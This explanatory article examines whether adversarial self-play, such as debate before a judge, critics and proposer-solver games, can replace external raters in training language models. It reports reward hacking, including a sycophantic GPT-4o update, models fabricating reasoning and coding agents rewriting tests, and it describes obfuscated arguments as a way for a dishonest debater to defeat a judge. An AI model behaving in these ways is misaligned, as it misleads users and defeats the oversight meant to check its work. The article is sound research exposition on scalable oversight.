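# Can self-generated adversarial feedback replace external raters in training AI systems?

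## What do external raters supply when an AI model is trained?

Self-generated adversarial feedback trains an AI system through opposition within the system itself. One copy of a model writes an answer, another copy attacks it, and the outcome provides the training signal. Proponents want this method to partly or entirely replace external raters. An external rater is any source of scores that the model in training does not control: a person, a judge model with fixed parameters, or a program that checks answers. Whether the method can replace these raters depends on what they contribute to training.

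### The training loop

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and developers adjust its parameters on an enormous body of writing until the predictions are good. At this stage the model continues documents and does not really answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Developers usually correct this by training the model on examples of questions with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and needs only scores, not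 example answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. In each round of training, the policy samples several answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each answer a number, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats many thousands of times with new prompts. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt. If three answers out of eight are right, those three become more likely and the other five less likely. If all eight are wrong, the comparison gives zero for every answer, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to fix this problem.

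Most versions that learn from preferences add a penalty for leaving the starting policy. What the algorithm maximizes is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the score, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the policy as it stood at the start. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over answers that the new policy gives, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. Suppose the starting policy gave some answer one time in a thousand and the new policy gives it one time in ten. The ratio is 100, its natural logarithm is about 4.6, and so each use of that answer costs 4.6β. The answer has to earn at least that much extra score to be worth the move. A large β keeps the policy near home and a small one leaves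 it free to chase reward.

The penalty guards against flaws in the scorer's reward. Without it, a policy can degenerate into producing gibberish that exploits those flaws, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*.

### Where the scores come from

People are the oldest of the three usual sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person compares answers and says which is better. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset in which a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change, and advised the user to check a current source. The person preferred the second reply.

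People cannot sit inside the loop and score every sample, so developers train a reward model to predict such choices. The standard assumption is that the probability of preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

A response has a 50% chance of winning if the scores are equal, 73% if it leads by one point, and 95% if it leads by three. Fitting $r$ to many human choices produces a scorer that runs at machine speed.

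OpenAI's InstructGPT, the model that made the method famous, shows the scale of the human contribution. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers per prompt. A single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this feedback to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without that training. But they agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group 69.6% of the time. The policy therefore learns from an approximation of the preferences of people who disagree about one comparison in four.

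Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a model instead of human contractors to label preferences. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a Reddit post and two summaries, had it reason about which was better, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the replies "1" and "2". Because models tend to favour an answer based on its position, the researchers repeated the comparison with the summaries swapped and averaged the results. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a summarisation policy with reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred this policy's summaries to the supervised baseline's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant.

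A more direct version drops the reward model and uses the judge's rating of each answer, from 1 to 10, as the reward. In one such run, on helpful dialogue, the judge was the same checkpoint as the starting policy, and people preferred the trained policy to the baseline 66% of the time. So a rater can be useful without being more capable than the model it rates. The judge was still an external rater in the sense used here, because it stayed frozen while the policy changed and Lee and colleagues wrote its instructions on what to look for.

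In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scorer is an ordinary program. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes a small open-source example, a model called nanochat that is trained on school mathematics problems. The program extracts the final number from the model's answer and compares it with the known solution. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Unit tests do the same for code. Part of the method's appeal is that a program is less susceptible to flattery than a reward model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that the method suits easily checked mathematics and code but does not extend to tasks that are hard to verify, which include most of what people ask a model to write.

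### Why a fixed scorer invites cheating

Reward hacking means earning more reward by exploiting errors in the scoring while the work itself fails to improve or gets worse. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true goal as $r^{\star}(x,y)$, the score that training actually uses as $\tilde r(x,y)$, and the gap between them as

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

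Reward hacking happens when training makes a model more likely to give answers that raise the proxy reward $\tilde r$ but lower the true reward $r^{\star}$. On this account, human, AI and program scorers are all vulnerable to it because each reduces a complex goal to a single number, and so gives very different answers the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one can score the same.

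A score reflects both an answer's quality and the scorer's error. Early in training, the sampled answers differ a great deal in quality, so picking the high scorers mostly picks better answers. Later, the easy improvements have run out, and error accounts for more of the remaining difference in scores. The algorithm reinforces high-scoring answers whether quality or error raised the score. A fixed scorer makes this worse because its errors don't change, so a policy that happens to exploit one can do so again in every later round. A learned reward model is also fitted to answers from the starting policy, and training moves the policy towards answers outside that data. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model stale. Retraining it on fresh answers helps but takes time.

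Lambert reproduces an early measurement of the effect by Anthropic. The researchers split a set of human preferences in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. Up to about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model carried over to the other, but later gains did not. The test probably understates the problem, because it can only reveal errors that one reward model makes and the other does not. If all the labelers shared a weakness, such as a taste for confident prose, a policy that exploited it would score higher on both models.

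Flattery is the best-known way for models to exploit human approval. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, so agreeable that when a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", it called this "incredibly powerful". Preference data that rewards supportive answers over accurate ones can push a model toward this behavior. AI judges have their own blind spots and stylistic biases, which a model can learn to exploit. Program checkers are harder to exploit, but Wang and colleagues list models that guess the right answer and make up the reasoning, and coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass.

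The penalty for moving away from the starting policy limits the damage from the scorer's flaws but does not fix them, and it discourages good changes as well as bad ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton conjecture that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something else is added to the process. They propose adding an opponent.

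### Reasons for wanting to do without raters

The plainest difference between human and AI labels is price. Lambert puts a single human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI label at under a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated $1.30 for a human label and roughly one to two cents for a synthetic one, then trained three small open models on whatever each budget would buy. Synthetic labels gave most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars. Human labels became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000 and never caught up on summarization. A language model judged which answers were better, which could bias the results towards synthetic data. The researchers found that its judgments matched their own about as often as two people agree with each other, but they checked only 50 comparisons per task.

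This supports using AI judges, which are external raters too, but it doesn't yet support adversarial feedback. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while the cheaper AI preferences have little noise but more bias. That matters for reward hacking because noise tends to average out over many labels, whereas bias skews them in a consistent direction that an optimizer can exploit.

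External raters are also slow. A typical contract for preference data delivers over six weeks, and specialists in mathematics or coding must be booked weeks ahead. Labels work best on answers from the current model, so they become less useful while the developers wait. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models, fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to read two long answers to a difficult query and choose between them.

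Agents now produce output that can take far longer than seven minutes to read. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that one attempt can run to millions of tokens. A million tokens of English is about 750,000 words, which a rater reading at an ordinary pace would need about fifty hours to get through before giving a single score.

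The last reason is that raters sometimes cannot judge the work, however much time or money they are given. A rater who cannot follow a proof, or cannot see why a piece of code will be hard to maintain, still has to choose an answer and does so by how the work looks, so training rewards appearance. The case for an opposing model is most interesting here, because it might show the rater what to look at.

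### Three jobs in one click

The person who preferred the answer about Ramaphosa did three things at once. They noticed that something was wrong with "Jacob Zuma". They decided which answer was right, either from memory or by looking up that Zuma left office in 2018. They also applied a standard for what makes a good answer, which allowed a longer reply with a caution about checking sources. Someone else might have wanted only the name.

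An opponent can find flaws in an answer. A second copy of the model can read a long transcript without tiring, and if it is rewarded for showing that the answer is wrong, training pushes it to search where the first copy did not. A critic that points to one bad line in a million-token transcript may also save the rater most of the fifty hours it would take to read it all. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about whether an opponent can also replace raters in deciding if the answer is right and in setting the standard for that decision.

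Deciding whether a criticism is right is difficult because the reward that teaches a critic to expose real errors also teaches it to allege false ones when the answer is correct. When two copies of a model disagree, a judge has to decide between them, and if the judge is the same model, its ruling may contain the same mistake as the answer. Proponents reply that a well-designed contest can favour the truthful side, because a false claim is harder to defend under attack than a true one. Supporting that claim requires both an argument and experiments.

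Training also requires a standard for judging answers. In a school mathematics exercise, the answer key contains the standard, but elsewhere somebody has to choose it. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Two copies of GPT-3 could not have discovered which order OpenAI wanted by arguing with each other. The researchers described their model as aligned to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves. A model trained on human writing has arguably already absorbed a good deal of what people value, but even in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model judges answers against written principles, people write the principles.

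Two claims about opposition therefore need separate treatment. The weaker claim is that an opponent makes an outside judge's verdict more reliable, which still requires the judge and the people who instruct it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend a version in which humans stop rating outputs and instead design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. A fairly simple test would be to train one policy with an opponent and one without, using the same judge, and measure both against correct answers that the judge never saw.

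The strong claim is that the contest between a model and its opponent can supply the reward alone, without a judge, answer key, tool or stock of human examples. Evidence for the weak claim does not support the strong one, because a critic that helps a judge do better does not replace the judge. The strong claim is also harder to test, because outside information gets in easily. The frozen judge in the dialogue experiment had the same parameters as the starting policy, but it worked from instructions that people had written. If all outside information were excluded, there would be no fixed scorer to hack, but nothing would detect the error if both copies drifted the same way.

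## How can disagreement inside a model be turned into a reward?

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer, so training on an argument between two copies of a model requires a rule that turns the argument's text into a number. Researchers have tried several such rules, which differ mainly in who or what makes the final decision.

### Debate before a judge

At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in the paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a very simple rule. One policy plays two roles under different prompts. As the answerer it solves a mathematics problem, and as the opposing critic it reads the solution and writes an attack on it. A smaller, frozen model then acts as judge. It reads the problem, the solution and the attack, and votes on whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times, and $r$ is the share of votes for the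 answerer:

$$R_{\text{answerer}} = r, \qquad R_{\text{critic}} = 1 - r$$

If six of the eight votes favour the answerer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

The two rewards always add up to one, which makes this a constant-sum game. One odd consequence is that the policy's reward, averaged over both roles, is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.5 at the end, however good or bad the policy has become. All the learning comes from comparing outputs within one role. To train the critic, the system holds a solution fixed and samples several attacks on it. Suppose four attacks leave the answerer with six, six, four and two votes. The critic's rewards are then 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with an average of about 0.44. A group comparison like GRPO's would make the last two attacks more likely and the first two less likely. (DeepMind's own algorithm is proprietary and may differ in detail.)

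These formulas depend on whether the solution is correct only through the judge's votes. The researchers tried two prompts for the critic. One told it to confirm correct solutions and criticize only material flaws, and the other told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. The critic's reward was $1-r$ under both, so a critic that followed the first prompt and said a solution was correct would receive almost no reward if the judge agreed.

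### Scoring an answer by its worst objection

Debate is one case of a more general game. Let $V(x,y,c)$ be the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ once someone has raised objection $c$. The answerer's policy $\pi$ tries to make the score high and the critic's policy $\kappa$ tries to make it low:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\ c\sim\kappa(\cdot\mid x,y)}\left[V(x,y,c)\right]$$

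Setting $V$ to the judge's share of votes gives debate back, since a critic that maximizes $1-r$ is minimizing $r$.

The minimum is easy to interpret when an answer has to be right in every respect. Let $V$ be 1 if the answer meets requirement $c$ and 0 if it does not. An answer meets all its requirements exactly when the smallest of these values is 1. *RLAC* (2025) derives its training game from this identity. If a biography makes eight factual claims and one is false, its average score is 0.875 but its minimum is 0. Once a critic has identified the false claim, nobody has to check the other seven. This saves even more checking for a computer program, because nobody could list every input that might break it.

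In practice the critic won't always find the requirement the answer meets least well. Any other requirement it names scores at least as high, so a weak critic makes answers look better than they are. If the critic kept picking one of the seven true claims, the biography would get full marks.

A judge that accepts bad arguments causes the opposite error. Suppose the judge scores a correct answer at 0.9 after a pedantic objection, 0.8 after an irrelevant one and 0.3 after a false but fluent one. The minimum is 0.3, so training would steer the answerer away from a correct answer. The game can reward truth only to the extent that $V$ tracks it, and $V$ has to come from outside the two players.

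### Tasks that the solver sometimes fails

The two copies can also be opponents over the question instead of the answer, with a proposer writing tasks and a solver attempting them. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model play both roles, using tasks about small computer programs. In one type of task, the proposer writes a program and an input, the Python interpreter runs the program, and the solver has to predict the output. Other tasks hide the input or the program instead. The solver's basic reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, although the full system gives −0.5 for a wrong answer and −1 for broken formatting.

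The proposer's reward depends on $s$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$R_{\text{proposer}} = \begin{cases} 1-s & \text{if } 0<s<1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1 \end{cases}$$

Giving zero reward for tasks that the solver always or never gets right removes the incentive to write trivial or impossible ones. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes this scheme as a common way to reward difficulty. With eight attempts per task, as in *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the reward is 0.875 if the solver succeeds once and 0.5 if it succeeds four times.

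It looks as if the proposer should aim for tasks on the very edge of the impossible, but chance works against that. If the solver's real probability of success is $p$ and it makes $n$ attempts, the proposer's average reward comes to

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

The second term is the probability that every attempt fails, in which case the proposer gets no reward. For eight attempts, the expression peaks when $p$ is about 0.26, meaning the solver gets the task right roughly one time in four. At $p = 0.01$, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, and the average reward is only about 0.07. As the solver improves, tasks it used to solve one time in four become easier and earn less reward, so the proposer has to find harder ones. *Explorer-Zero* alternates between the two roles, holding the solver fixed while measuring the proposer's tasks, and gives the proposer zero for any task whose completion it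 cannot verify.

*Search Self-play* (2025), which trains agents to answer questions with a search tool, leaves out the special cases and gives the proposer a reward of $1-s$. The proposer therefore gains exactly what the solver loses, and its reward has the same form as the critic's in debate. On its own, this reward is highest for questions that nobody can answer, so the method depends heavily on making sure that each question has a right answer.

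These systems use Python, the proof checker Lean or a stored answer to check the solver's work, which the proposer never disputes. Without such an outside check, the proposer could write its own solution and compare it with the solver's. But *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) points out that there is no particular reason to believe the proposer over the solver, because both roles start from the same model. In that paper, they also share the same parameters throughout. When there are no tests to run, its method instead uses a majority vote among the solver's answers.

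### Disagreement with nobody to settle it

Suppose a designer removes the judge, the interpreter and the stored answer, and rewards the copies according to how far apart they are. The answerer gives a probability $a$ that its answer is correct, the critic gives a probability $b$, and the signal is

$$d = |a - b|$$

If the answerer scores an answer at 0.9 for correctness and the critic scores it at 0.2, their disagreement is 0.7 whether the answer is right or wrong. The answerer is nearly right and the critic badly wrong if the answer is right, and the reverse is true if it is wrong. The training algorithm therefore can't use the disagreement alone to choose which copy to reinforce.

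Any formula that uses only $a$ and $b$ has this problem, because the same two numbers give the same reward whether the answer is right or wrong. The reward can differ between the two cases if the formula also includes one outside fact, whether the answer is right. Let $t$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and suppose each copy loses the square of the distance between its number and $t$. When the answer is right, the answerer loses 0.01 and the critic loses 0.64. When it is wrong, the answerer loses 0.81 and the critic loses 0.04.

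Changing the sign of the reward doesn't help either. If the copies earn more for agreeing, they can get the maximum reward by both giving every answer 0.9, including false ones. If they earn more for disagreeing, they can get it by having one always give 1 and the other always give 0.

Disagreement can still help decide which answers to send to a rater, if answers with a wide gap have turned out wrong more often than others. But someone has to check earlier answers to establish that pattern, and training on the gap would probably destroy it, because the copies would learn to produce whatever gap earned the most reward.

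The critic's 0.2 may well often rest on something concrete, such as a bad line in a proof, while the answerer's 0.9 rests on very little. That is a reason to give the bad line to someone who has to assess it, which brings back debate with a judge. The designer could also decide that the critic is usually better informed and use $b$ itself as the reward. This makes the critic the judge, with all the problems of a judge that can be wrong.

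### What "actor-critic" means

In reinforcement learning, the common term "actor-critic" usually refers to a policy, called the actor, and a learned estimate $V(s)$ of the reward still to come from situation $s$, called the critic. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) follows this usage. The critic in this sense does not oppose the actor, and the term "value critic" distinguishes it from a critic that does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to 1983, when Barto and colleagues used a two-part system to balance a pole.

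For a language model, the situation $s$ can be the text so far, and adding a token leads to a new situation $s'$. After each step the method computes the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward received at that step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose the value critic's estimate was 0.5, the step brought no immediate reward, and the estimate for the new situation is 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the error is $0 + 0.72 - 0.5 = 0.22$, so the step went better than expected. The method uses this error to update both parts:

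$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha_c\,\delta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha_a\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The first update moves the estimate towards what happened. The second changes the actor's parameters $\theta$ so that action $a$ becomes more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one. The constants $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_a$ set the step sizes. This method gives the actor a less noisy signal than the total reward of a whole episode would.

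The error $\delta$ is a kind of disagreement between an estimate made before a step and one made after it. But the value critic is trained only to predict accurately, so it is not rewarded when the actor does badly. *Model-based actor-critic* (2020) describes the actor and critic as typically having complementary rather than opposed objectives.

Setting the reward to zero at every step shows how much this kind of disagreement depends on the outside. At the last step of an episode nothing follows, so $V(s') = 0$ and $\delta = -V(s)$. If $\alpha_c$ is 0.1, each visit removes a tenth of the estimate, and an initial value of 1 falls to about 0.005 after 50 visits. The situation before it is then predicting something close to zero, so its estimate shrinks too, and so on back to the start of the episode. Once every estimate is zero,

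$$\delta = 0 + \gamma \cdot 0 - 0 = 0$$

and the actor's update is zero as well. The initial estimates do push the actor about a little before they fade, but they are arbitrary and contain nothing about the task. Neural networks may settle less neatly than a table of separate estimates, though they have no more information to learn from. Ordinary actor-critic training therefore presupposes an external reward.

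A value critic can be made into a real opponent, as Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a log of past actions and rewards and cannot try anything new. Many different value estimates fit such a log, because it has no information about actions that nobody took. The critic looks for an estimate $f$ that fits the log but makes the actor look as bad as possible next to the logged behavior:

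$$\min_{f}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\right] + \beta\,\mathcal{E}(\pi,f)$$

The first term is the advantage that $f$ assigns to the actor's choices over the logged actions. The second, $\mathcal{E}$, penalizes $f$ for inconsistency with the logged rewards and the states that followed. Under their assumptions, Cheng and colleagues prove that the best actor in this game does at least as well as the logged behavior for any $\beta \geq 0$.

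At $\beta = 0$ the rewards drop out and only the opposition between actor and critic is left. If the critic can choose from a rich enough set of estimates, it can make almost any departure from the log look like a mistake, so the actor's safest option is to copy the log. Without rewards, then, the game teaches only imitation, and any skill the actor gains comes from whoever produced the log.

### An adversary that encourages exploration

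Flet-Berliac, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Guided Actor-Critic*, kept the ordinary actor and value critic and added a separate adversary. They were working on games in which rewards are very rare, such as mazes where an agent scores only by reaching a distant room. An agent that moves at random may never see a reward, so it never learns. Their adversary is a network that tries to predict the actor's next action, and the actor receives a bonus for actions that the adversary considered unlikely. The bonus is added to $A$, an estimate built from temporal-difference errors of how much better an action was than average:

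$$A' = A + c\left[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{adv}}(a \mid s)\right]$$

If the actor chooses an action half the time and the adversary assigned it a 10% chance, the bracket is $\log 5$, or about 1.6. If the adversary also assigned it 50%, the bracket is zero. The weight $c$ was around 0.0004 in one of the maze tasks and shrank steadily over training, so the bonus matters most when the agent has found no reward and $A$ is close to zero. The adversary learns more slowly than the actor, so its predictions resemble the actor's recent behavior, and the bonus pushes the actor towards actions it hasn't been taking.

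This was effective at helping the agent find rewards. In a three-dimensional game with nine rooms, where the best route to the goal takes 270 steps, the agent's average return reached 0.74 after two million steps, when five other exploration methods were still at zero. Two of them caught up by six million steps. The game still provided the reward for reaching the goal, and the adversary helped the agent get there sooner.

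Flet-Berliac and colleagues also removed the task reward in a ten-room maze. The agent still reached the goal in about 15% of episodes, while random agents never did. This comes close to learning from opposition alone, but the maze's layout helped a lot. The agent couldn't see the goal, but staying unpredictable meant opening doors and entering new rooms, and the goal was in the farthest one. The implementation also used counts of visited states to encourage exploration in every task except the nine-room game, so the adversary may not account for all of the 15%. A similar bonus for unpredictability would be a poor guide in mathematics, where unexpected wrong answers vastly outnumber unexpected right ones.

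### An actor and a critic that cooperate

Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025), in *ACC-Collab*, use the same vocabulary for something different again. Their actor and critic are both language models, and they are on the same side. The actor answers a question, the critic comments, and the actor revises its answer, over five rounds. Training adjusts the actor's parameters $\theta_a$ and the critic's parameters $\theta_c$ to maximize one shared quantity:

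$$\max_{\theta_a}\ \max_{\theta_c}\ \Pr\left(\text{the actor's final answer} = y\right)$$

where $y$ is the known correct answer. Both operators are maxima, whereas an opposing critic would have a minimum.

A comment in the middle of a discussion has no right answer to compare it with, so the researchers simulate another round several times and score the comment by the share of simulations that end in the correct answer. They also prompt the models to steer some responses towards the correct answer and others away from it. Suppose an ordinary comment leads to the correct answer in 40% of simulations and a steered one does so in 70%. If the gain of 30 percentage points is above a set threshold, the two comments become a training pair with the steered one preferred. The researchers then train the models on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the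 preferred text relative to the other without a separate reward model. The method therefore uses the answer key both to score comments and to steer responses.

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, a trained pair based on Llama 3 8B reached 88.7% accuracy, compared with about 81% for untrained copies that discussed the questions. But a pair based on the smaller Gemma 2 2B did worse than untrained copies on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, scoring 51% instead of 58%.

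The untrained critics were too agreeable and let wrong answers through. In the examples that Estornell and colleagues examined, the trained critics disagreed more readily and in more detail. The reward included nothing for disagreement itself, but training encouraged objections because they helped the actor reach the answer in the key. A critic can apparently learn to object without being set up as the actor's opponent, provided that someone has the right answers. Estornell and colleagues list this dependence on easily established answers among the method's limitations.

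Method names in this field are a poor guide to what the models are doing. For example, *ACC-Debate* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, called the cooperative method "debate". The table below sorts the methods by their reward, which is a better guide.

| Signal | Who opposes | Who or what decides | What is outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate before a judge | A copy that earns $1-r$ | The judge's votes | The frozen judge and its instructions |
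| Worst objection (max-min) | A critic that seeks the lowest score | Whatever computes $V$ | The source of $V$ |
| Proposer and solver | A proposer that earns more for harder tasks | Python, Lean or a stored answer | The program or the answer |
| Raw disagreement | A second estimate | Nobody | Nothing |
| Ordinary actor-critic | Nobody; the value critic only predicts | The task's reward | The reward |
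| The offline game of Cheng and colleagues | A pessimistic value critic | The logged rewards | The log of actions and rewards |
| The exploration bonus of Flet-Berliac and colleagues | A network that predicts the actor's actions | The game's reward | The game and its goal |
| The cooperating pair of Estornell and colleagues | Nobody; the critic helps the actor | The answer key | The answer key |

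## Why might an honest answer survive a determined opponent?

Training on a judge's votes favours true answers only if they win more often than false ones. *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 OpenAI paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, argues that they should. It proposes a game in which two copies of a model see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Neither copy has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

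Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go. A novice can't tell whether a strong program's move is good, but another copy of the program can reply with a move of its own, the first copy can reply to that, and so on to the end of the game. The novice then only has to count the score.

### Narrowing a dispute to one number

One of their examples is a debate about how many prime numbers there are in some range. A small version uses the numbers from 0 to 63, which include 18 primes. Suppose the answerer claims there are 19. The judge can add, and can test whether one number is prime, but doesn't have time to test all 64.

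When the critic disputes a count, the answerer must split the range in half and give a count for each half. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the disputed count. Two true counts would add up to the true total, so if the total is false, at least one of these counts is also false, and the critic picks that half.

| Range in dispute | Answerer's count | Answerer's counts for the two halves | Half the critic disputes |
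|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 48–49 |
| 48–49 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 49 |

The answerer is now committed to 49 being prime, but 49 is 7 × 7, so the answerer loses after six additions and one test by the judge. If the answerer had said 18 and split it honestly, every count would have been right and the critic would have lost whichever half it picked. Even for the numbers up to a trillion, about 40 halvings would be enough.

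The debate is short because it follows a single branch of the argument, and the same is true of a debate in words. Suppose two debaters are asked where to go on holiday, and one says Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. If the first debater had switched to Hawaii instead of objecting to Bali, it should have lost, because Bali was a sufficient objection to Alaska and the debater had not answered it.

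### What the complexity result proves

Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem by replacing the person with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube.

Suppose first that a single adviser hands the judge a piece of evidence $x$ and nobody objects. The judge can then settle a question $q$ if the answer is yes exactly when some evidence passes the check:

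$$\exists x:\ H(q,x)=1$$

Questions of this form make up the class NP. One example is "Does this number have a factor other than 1 and itself?", because the adviser can name a factor and the judge can check it by dividing. The exact number of primes below a trillion is harder to prove this way, because pointing to any one number doesn't establish the total.

With an opponent, the form becomes

$$\exists x_0\ \forall x_1\ \exists x_2 \cdots:\ H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

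The answerer can force a win, as in a board game, if it can make an opening statement and then answer whatever the critic says until the judge accepts. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debates can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is in this class because a program can go through the numbers one by one and remember only its place and the count so far. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe that it is much larger.

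The theorem assumes that both debaters always find the best move, however much computing that takes, and that $H$ is never wrong. It also doesn't show that training would lead to optimal play. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

A lone adviser is limited to NP only when the judge receives the adviser's evidence and can't ask questions. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a judge who can put random questions to one adviser can settle any problem in PSPACE without an opponent. But his method needs an exact definition of the check, and nobody has that for human judgment. A trainer can only ask people questions and record their answers. As Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Shamir's theorem fails when the check includes a black box such as human judgment,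 but two competing debaters can still make efficient checking possible. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) does construct single-adviser proofs for computations whose result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers changed, but not every computation has such a proof.

### Showing a flaw and finding one

In the prime debate, the critic needed only one division to show that 49 isn't prime, but steering the debate to 49 was harder because the critic had to know which half was wrong each time. For lies to be hard to defend, the critic must be able to find the flaw, and the judge must be able to recognize it once someone points it out.

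A judge may not recognize an honest answer. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, a concern Irving and colleagues raise. They suggest training judges, choosing better ones and taking majority votes. Model judges also have trouble. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a debating model with a weaker judge on code and logic puzzles, and a critic helped in three. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it added little.

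In a small experiment in the 2018 paper, two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one that it had named in advance. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the debates. When the liar did not have to commit to one digit, the honest debater won only 74.4%. This setup was fairly favourable to honesty, because a revealed pixel can't be false. The debaters were also search programs that could consult the judge as often as they liked, so they could easily find good moves.

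### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes debates between people, many of them about physics. Barnes and Christiano dealt with several dishonest tactics by changing the rules. For example, some debaters used a word ambiguously and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To counter this, they added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that has no information about what came later in the debate.

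They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal error that neither side can locate. A dishonest debater could often build one by choosing a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, arguing for it, and repeating. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

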